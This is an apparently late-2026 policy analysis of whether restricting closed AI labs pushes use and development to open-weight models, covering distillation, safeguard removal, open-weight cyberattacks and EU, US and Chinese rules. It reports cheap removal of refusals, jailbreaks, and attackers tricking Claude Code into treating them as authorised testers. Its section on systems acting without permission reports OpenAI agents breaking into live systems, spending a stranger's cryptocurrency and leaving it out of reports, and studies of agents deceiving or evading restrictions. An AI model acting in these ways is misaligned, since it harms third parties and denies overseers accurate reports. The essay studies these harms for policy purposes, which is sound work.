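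A limit on computing power would set the closed labs back less than a full pause would. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling contributes equally, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

It expects delayed releases to do even less damage, because the labs would keep improving their models in private. If following American labs puts Chinese labs about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold each model back for six months longer, the Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material. The gap between the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, might hardly change. An independent developer would still gain on the publicly available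 models and might attract users who did not want to wait.

### What happened after access tightened

For the first four months, even a real pause would not show which account is right, because an independent developer and a pure follower would close the gap at the same speed. After that, the independent developer would pull ahead and the follower would stop. The best available evidence is therefore what has happened since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to block distillation more aggressively.

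Chinese developers seem to depend partly on distilling from frontier models. New safeguards against distillation were reportedly one reason for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that they had also slowed Moonshot, which began to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other Chinese companies have turned to Google too. They probably would not do this if the outputs were not very useful to them. Earlier in the year, MiniMax similarly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

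Chinese developers have kept releasing models, though. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic announced its new defences, but it must have done most of the training before the announcement. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, may be better evidence of homegrown progress. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it perform like models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm that, Z.ai made a substantial advance without the larger model it had planned.

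The crackdown is a weak test because Google's and Meta's models remained available as teachers and it lasted only about two months before the American rule on overseas chips took effect. Overseas rentals provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, both the chip rule and the safeguards could be responsible.

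Comparing progress across skills might separate the two causes. A shortage of chips should slow progress in every subject. Hidden reasoning should do more harm in mathematics, where the working is the valuable part, than in coding, where the actions stay visible. If Chinese models trained since September fall behind much more in mathematics than in coding, lost distillation is the likelier cause. A developer could settle the question more directly by training the same model with and without the closed labs' outputs and publishing both results, but the developers accused of distillation have no reason to do so.

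If an open-weight model clearly beat every closed model on difficult private tests, that would show that open models do more than follow closed ones. Distillation doesn't make this impossible. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes that lead largely to distillation from Opus. No open-weight model has taken such a lead, but this doesn't prove that open models only follow, because a shortage of chips could keep even a fully independent developer behind.

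## Whether use of open-weight models is more dangerous

Even if users and research moved to open-weight models, total risk would rise only if the activity did more harm there than on closed models. Publishing a model's weights removes controls, but the amount of extra harm depends on how well those controls worked, how capable the open-weight model is, and who moves to it.

### Which safeguards survive publication

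| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model at an inference provider | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user gets around them | Same, if the provider runs the original version | User can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Provider may run them | User can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Developer can see requests | Provider can see requests | None |
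| Account suspension | Yes | Yes, but the customer can go to another provider | No account to suspend |
| Patching | Reaches every user at once | When the provider installs the new version | Only if the user installs it |
| Recall | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | Provider can stop offering the model | Impossible |

Of the six, only trained refusals are part of the weights, and people can remove them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 for about $4,400. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of requests on three sets of harmful prompts and matched the original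 on science tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result agrees with the earlier experiments.

Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards. Users may not need the skill, though, because other people publish altered copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common term for models that don't refuse requests, though many are probably variants of the same few. Sometimes there are few safeguards to remove. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the hacking tasks that the security company Irregular gave it.

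Safety flaws in open-weight models get fixed slowly, if at all. In September the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to explain how to make bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the flaw to Moonshot, the model's developer, which had not replied by the time CBS News covered the story in October. Moonshot could block the technique on its own service, but not in copies that users had already downloaded.

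### Tamper resistance and filtered training data

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. They measure a safeguard by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning (adjustments of the weights) it withstands. Developers often report that their safeguards hold against thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the longer-lasting ones tend to make the model less knowledgeable and fluent. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these safeguards weaken as training continues.

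A more promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It works best when developers remove a whole technical field, such as the biology most relevant to weapons. One such filter needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But another team found that filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering also does little to change general behaviour, such as willingness to help with harmful requests.

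Filtering training data also can't prevent a model from using information it gets later. In one experiment, a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a developer can hardly remove a model's ability to attack without also removing its ability to defend. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its hacking ability even though Moonshot filtered its training data.

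Few developers check what their models can do after someone has tampered with them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before releasing it. OpenAI reported that even maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below its threshold for high risk. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of a frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models had similar scores, so gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Bengio and colleagues warn that many such small additions can still increase risk greatly.

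### How well closed safeguards work

Closed models' safeguards also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past them at a high rate, despite recent improvements. Letting customers fine-tune a closed model adds a further risk, because they can disguise harmful training data as harmless (*TamperBench*, 2026). And a developer can recall a closed model only while nobody else has its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

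A closed developer has several chances to stop misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Its safeguards had not prevented this, but Anthropic found the accounts, banned and reported them, and used what it learned to improve its defences. If these people had used a downloaded model instead, its developer could not have seen their requests.

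Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is also easier to misuse than Claude, even before anyone modifies it. When testers used a pretext, the unmodified GLM-5.3 took part in harmful tasks 64% of the time with one kind and 92% with another, while Claude with its safeguards on never did. Anthropic designed the tests and knows Claude's safeguards well, so the real difference is probably smaller.

### Evidence of actual harm

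*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes the best-documented attacks with open-weight models. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source tool that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that they targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026 and got into ten of them or took their data. At an American teachers' union, they gained access to more than a million member records. They used GLM-5.2 for 13 operations and DeepSeek's V4 models for 12, and none of these models refused.

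Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team carried out all of these attacks. It thinks AI increased their number but not their sophistication, since most relied on familiar flaws such as weak passwords and unpatched software. Other groups also use Cairn, and Arghire (2026) counts at least three in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*.

In October a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a similar tool, ARTEX, to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group mostly used DeepSeek, and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework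 spreads to another China-linked group*. Price may have mattered as much as missing safeguards. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which at mid-2026 list prices would have cost about $200 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $7,000 on GPT-5.5.

In an earlier case, which Unit 42 described in July, a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai tried American models but relied on DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks the American companies' controls probably led him to the most permissive model. OpenAI confirmed that it had refused requests and disabled an account that it believes was his. But he used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so it could have monitored him and closed his account too. The provider's laxity therefore mattered here, rather than the published weights. The model also didn't break into any systems on its own; the confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations, came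 from attacks the hacker carried out by hand.

Attackers also combine open-weight and closed models. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign in which hackers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro to plan attacks and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry them out, after tricking Claude Code into treating them as authorised testers. The harm from such a campaign can't sensibly be attributed to either model alone.

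Outside hacking, the clearest harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is a serious reason not to publish such models without stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that restrictions on frontier labs push users to open-weight models, because the harm would be the same if nobody restricted Claude or GPT.

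These cases show that open-weight models do harm, but not how much harm they do per user. Closed developers can search their own records for misuse, while outsiders often learn about an attacker's private set-up only by luck. Unit 42, for example, discovered the Zhuhai hacker because his AI agent accidentally put his files online. Public cases therefore probably undercount harm from open-weight models. It is also unclear how many of the attacks would have happened anyway with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

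### Research, private use and defence

Open weights have benefits that closed services can't easily match. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier that they could not have done with only an API. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, companies can run a model privately to protect sensitive source code, but they then have to do their own logging and monitoring.

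Companies disagree about how open-weight models affect security. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

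Zhang notes that attackers have a structural advantage because they need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers in the short term. However, most organisations that the Cairn users breached needed to fix old flaws rather than get a better AI model.

### What the evidence does to the break-even rate

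Most people who lose a closed model are ordinary customers. They will write much the same code and emails on an open-weight model, and do about as much accidental harm, so average harm per user may barely change even if misuse becomes much worse. Splitting the averages in the break-even condition into accidental harm and misuse shows both effects:

h_c = a + m(1 − b)H

h_o = a + m′kH

Here *a* is the accidental harm per request, which is the same on closed and open-weight models. On closed models, a share *m* of requests is malicious, safeguards stop a share *b* of those, and each one that succeeds does harm *H*. Among the requests that move to an open-weight model, the malicious share is *m′*. Nothing stops the malicious requests there, but each does less harm, *kH* with *k* < 1, because the model is weaker.

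Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 requests cause 900 points of accidental harm, and that ten of the requests are malicious and would each cause 100 points of harm if they succeeded. Suppose also that closed safeguards stop 80% of misuse and that *k* is one half.

| Harm per 10,000 requests | Closed | Open-weight | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, same mix of users | 1,100 | 1,400 | 79% |
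| Misuse only, same mix of users | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| Misuse only, malicious share triples among requests that move | 200 | 1,500 | 13% |
| Misuse only, same mix, closed safeguards stop just half | 500 | 500 | 100% |

In the first row, a restriction increases harm only if more than 79% of use moves to open-weight models. For misuse alone, the figure is 40%, or 13% if malicious users are much more likely to switch. The argument depends heavily on how well closed models' safeguards work. If they stop only half of misuse, as in the last row, the weaker open-weight model is no more dangerous than the closed one.

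Malicious users could be overrepresented or underrepresented among those who switch to open-weight models. Refusals push away malicious users in particular, as in Zhuhai. But a suspension of Claude doesn't displace attackers who already use DeepSeek, so the worst users may be underrepresented among those who switch.

The capability discount *k* depends on which model users lose access to. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned known vulnerabilities into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests a *k* close to one. The newest closed models are further ahead. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

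### Systems that act without their developers' permission

A developer's own AI system can also do harm without anyone asking it to, and the most serious known incidents of this kind in 2026 happened at closed labs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data instead broke into live systems and took private records. It also reports that another model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Suspending customers' accounts doesn't prevent such incidents, because the developer runs the system itself.

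Reuters found at least 20 studies that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. It found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control. This lack of evidence doesn't show that open-weight models are safer, because they are less capable than the best closed ones, and a private user whose agent misbehaves may not notice or report it.

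Customers do not transfer this danger by switching models. But if an open-weight developer built an equally capable model with the same faults, publishing its weights would make the danger worse, because everything built on the model would inherit those faults.

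## Compute thresholds and release rules that cover open developers

Most of the major laws on frontier AI, as written, cover developers of open-weight models, contrary to the displacement argument's fifth premise. The European Union's AI Act and the American state laws each set a compute threshold, and developers above it have duties whether or not they publish the weights. However, the White House's testing framework leaves out open-weight models, and enforcers may have no means of punishing some of the companies a law covers.

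### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document each model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its faults or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

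Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's duties. They don't have to write the documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they lose the exemption and have the same duties as OpenAI. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model also doesn't qualify if its licence restricts commercial use or requires a separate agreement from large users. A model of any size would therefore probably not qualify under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the MIT licence would meet the conditions.

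The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or order it to withdraw a model. These powers began in August 2026, although models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, gave no rights to companies based there. Under the guidelines, a firm that builds an excluded model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties itself. A firm can hardly document or test the training of a model it only downloaded, so most would probably choose another model.

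### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which, as Toh and Jain note, used it as a reporting threshold. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents to the state and, when it deploys a new model, publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

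Publishing a model's weights does little to change a developer's obligations under SB 53. The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering it for download. A large developer's plan must explain how it secures unreleased weights, but this requirement becomes irrelevant once the weights are public. The law does not forbid any release, so a company may publish a dangerous model as long as it makes the required disclosures.

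New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have counted some distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million to make. Lawmakers dropped these provisions when they aligned the Act with California's SB 53.

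Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to both laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The summary covers a federal bill that would override all three. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the recent state laws share the 10²⁶ threshold, define a large developer similarly, and apply their basic duties regardless of a developer's revenue.

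Revenue tests indirectly favour some open developers. A start-up that gives its weights away may train a model as large as a closed rival's and still earn too little to count as a large developer. Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia don't benefit, because their other businesses bring in far more than the $500 million threshold.

### SB 1047 and the dispute over modified copies

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut down such a model completely before they began training it, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after a fierce campaign against it.

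A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on open weights. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit this duty to copies the developer controlled. Publishing the weights therefore did not break the shutdown rule, although the developer still had to take reasonable care before release.

That duty of care extended to copies that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million, so the original developer had to take reasonable care that those copies would not cause critical harm. If the fine-tuning cost more than that and used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fine-tuner became responsible instead. Opponents objected that no developer can foresee what strangers will do with its weights. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

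The duty would have been harder for open developers, who cannot correct a mistake after release. But a test of the unmodified model would give a regulator little information about the versions that malicious users would run. For that reason, Toh and Jain would release the most capable models only through controlled access. A less drastic rule could require every developer to test a maliciously fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to release the model only if that version is below a set level of danger.

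Newsom's own objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would revive the shutdown duty. It would require companies with substantial revenue from a model to be able to stop running it or cut off customers. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models are exempt because the duty applies only to models that a company hosts. The bill therefore fits the fifth premise better than SB 1047 did.

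### The White House's testing framework

The White House's new safety tests exclude American as well as Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. News reports in August 2026 described the exclusion as one for Chinese open-weight models, including Fung (2026), *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models from govt*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and these accounts come from people who attended or heard about its meetings with industry on 4 August.

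Companies voluntarily submit closed models for a 30-day review before release. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the review excludes open models because closed developers control their weights and release dates, which makes early testing feasible. But officials could have tested Amazon's Ergo just as easily before its December launch.

Chinese models are harder to include because the framework relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned in the same article that the exclusion could help Chinese open-weight companies. The review alone should help them only modestly, since it delays a closed model by about a month and most estimates put open-weight models at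 least four months behind closed ones.

The decision to exclude open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering extending the framework to these models. Meanwhile, the demands on closed labs have grown. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the administration's approach by December as in effect a licensing regime, with approval required before release. If open-weight models are still excluded, the rules now favour them more than they did in August.

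### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply to anyone in American interstate or foreign commerce who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Every such developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI over three years:

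| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk plan, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no general exemption for open weights in these provisions, and it gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that opens an API before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, might therefore have to report twice.

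The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though the suspension would not affect copies of the weights that were already public.

One early critic, whom thezvi mentions, feared that a hostile regulator could move the thresholds to catch more open-source models. But the July text only lets the regulator raise them. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in sixteen months with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would fall below the threshold, which only Congress could lower.

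Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, has since revised it. The July version would have replaced state laws on frontier safety, but the new one would override only weaker ones, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Other bills would restrict releases directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as release, an American open-weight developer would need the same approval as OpenAI. A 2025 bill would ban the deployment of covered models, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer takes part in federal testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that bills from Senator Bernie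 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists.

None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities would have to reintroduce them.

### A large foreign model and two small descendants

To see how these rules differ, suppose a start-up in Beijing trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, publishes the weights under the MIT licence, and sells API access in Europe and the United States. It earns $300 million a year and has spent $600 million on AI in three years.

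Two small Californian companies then use the model. One fine-tunes it on a billion tokens. If the model uses 104 billion weights per token, like K3.1 Pro, this takes 6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The other distils it by training an existing 8-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens of the original model's answers, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, this distillation run takes about 700 chip-hours, or roughly $2,000 at $3 an hour.

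| Rule | Beijing start-up | Company that fine-tunes | Company that distils |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties, including those for systemic risk | No duties as a model developer | No duties as a model developer |
| California's SB 53 | Report at release, incident reports | None | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Shutdown ability, testing, reasonable care | None, since the start-up remains responsible for the copy | Probably none |
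| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Report at release, incident reports | Probably none | None |
| White House framework | None | None | None |

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For the Beijing model, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning. Gomes calls the threshold a blind spot because it doesn't account for the removal of safeguards.

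California's law leaves a similar gap. Its definitions, as published by Counsel Stack, count the computation used for both original training and later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy may count as a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, enough computation itself to meet the threshold. A company that fine-tunes an existing model can therefore produce a frontier model without having any duties for it under the law.

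The distilled model is even further from being covered by these rules. It is a different model with its own weights, and none of the rules adds the computation used to train its teacher to its total. Even New York's abandoned clause on distillation would not have covered it, because the model cost far less than $5 million. Both companies would still have to obey criminal law and any rules on particular uses, such as those for medical software.

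### Whether an exemption makes developers publish

If governments exempt open models from costly rules, they may encourage developers to publish weights. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models this incentive as a game between two companies. A generalist owns a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A specialist then pays to fine-tune it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets the minimum openness θ that counts as open-source and imposes a penalty p on any model below it.

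The generalist keeps the model essentially closed if

p < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. α₁ also determines the revenue. δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε measures the gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model.

Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. Without regulation, the generalist earns 0.49 by staying closed. If the regulator sets θ at 0.2, a penalty of 0.27 is enough to make the generalist open the model that far. If θ is 0.4, the penalty has to be 0.54, which is more than the generalist earns, so it withdraws the model.

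The researchers find three possible results of regulation:

- The generalist pays the penalty and stays closed, or leaves the market. Both companies lose and the model becomes no more open.
- Both companies gain. This can happen when the original model is weak, because the specialist's improvements add more revenue than the generalist gives up.
- The generalist opens a strong model and loses income, while the specialist gains and improves it further.

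An exemption for open models should therefore attract developers of weaker models first, since a strong model earns more if it stays closed. Meta and Alibaba have recently kept some of their best models closed, which is consistent with this. The EU's exemption doesn't encourage frontier developers to release their models openly, because it doesn't cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model is theoretical, and its assumptions limit how well it applies to displacement. It has only one generalist, so customers cannot leave a regulated company for an open-weight rival. It also treats openness and better performance as good in themselves and leaves out safety risks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

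### Which developers the rules can reach

A rule that covers open developers works best on large training runs by companies that could lose customers if they broke it. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for more than three months, which is hard to hide. Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral have offices, staff and revenue in the jurisdictions where the rules are made. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, so it has a reason to comply with the AI Act even though it is based in China.

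The Beijing start-up in the example faces less risk. If it has no European assets, the Commission may never collect a fine, and the start-up could stop selling in Europe and leave the weights on a server in China. California could not impose a civil penalty because the start-up earns less than $500 million. Stronger pressure would have to come from the Chinese government, which has proposed export controls on AI models, or from the hubs and inference providers that distribute the weights.

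The American thresholds may also be too high to catch the leading open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens but would need about 160 trillion to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion tokens. Unless Moonshot used far more data than that or a great deal of reinforcement learning, K3.1 Pro is probably above the European threshold and below the American ones. Outsiders cannot check this from the weights, which show the model's size but not how long its developer trained it.

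The rules therefore weaken the fifth premise more for capability work than for use. No duty on developers would stop users from switching to open-weight models that are already public. But regulators could set conditions that a company must meet before publishing a much stronger successor, if the company did business in their jurisdiction.

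## China's proposed export controls on its own models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the country's most advanced models. The draft would let open-weight releases continue, but it would also give officials a licensing procedure that they could later use to delay or block them. The Chinese government can stop a start-up in Beijing from publishing its weights, whereas the European Commission may never collect a fine from one. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the fifth premise depends heavily on whether Beijing chooses to block their release.

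### What the draft covers

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. The current edition, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has a short list of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and a much longer list of restricted ones, which need an export licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

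The proposal would prohibit the export of AI systems that write malicious code and keep altering it to escape detection, if the systems meet specified performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

The most important restriction for open-weight models applies to the core technology of leading large models. This means the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training or use. On the reading in ChinaTalk (2026), a model needs to meet only one of three criteria:

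- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in California's law.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or similar qualities.

A Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), instead says the restricted models are those trained on "important data" and either having 2 trillion parameters or ranking in the top ten. That would make the rule much narrower. But JT&N agrees with ChinaTalk that the technical criteria are alternatives, and treats important data as a separate item. Important data is a step below core data and broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model trained on it would need a licence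 whatever its size, unless the developer could lawfully have obtained the data from public sources, or the data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer took certain precautions. A model not covered by this item could still need a licence because of its size or rank.

### Which models meet the criteria

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites, so the computation criterion would not yet cover anyone. The other two would cover most of the leading models:

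| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | World's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below | Above | Probably, on overall performance |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Below | Above | Depends on the ranking |
| GLM-5.2 | Below | Below (744 billion) | Probably at its release, on coding |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Below | Below | Yes, if OpenRouter's ranking by use counts |

The 2-trillion-parameter threshold suits Chinese developers' designs better than a compute threshold. Their largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so their total training compute understates what they can do. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below the threshold.

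The top-ten criterion would be harder to avoid. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. With five measures, as many as fifty models could hold a top-ten place at once, even with only one ranking per measure. Unlike the American thresholds, this criterion also adjusts as models improve, because a better model pushes older ones down the list.

Weights that are already public would be exempt, so the draft would not affect copies of any open-weight model in the table. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that the rules might have covered DeepInfer, because it speeds up V4.1-Flash,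 the most-used model on OpenRouter. It is unknown whether DeepSeek hurried the release to avoid the rules.

### How a covered model could still leave China

The commerce ministry explained in a question-and-answer statement that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the statement, which implies different treatment for each way of taking the same restricted model abroad:

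| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | No licence |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | No licence |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Running the model on the developer's own servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Giving unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

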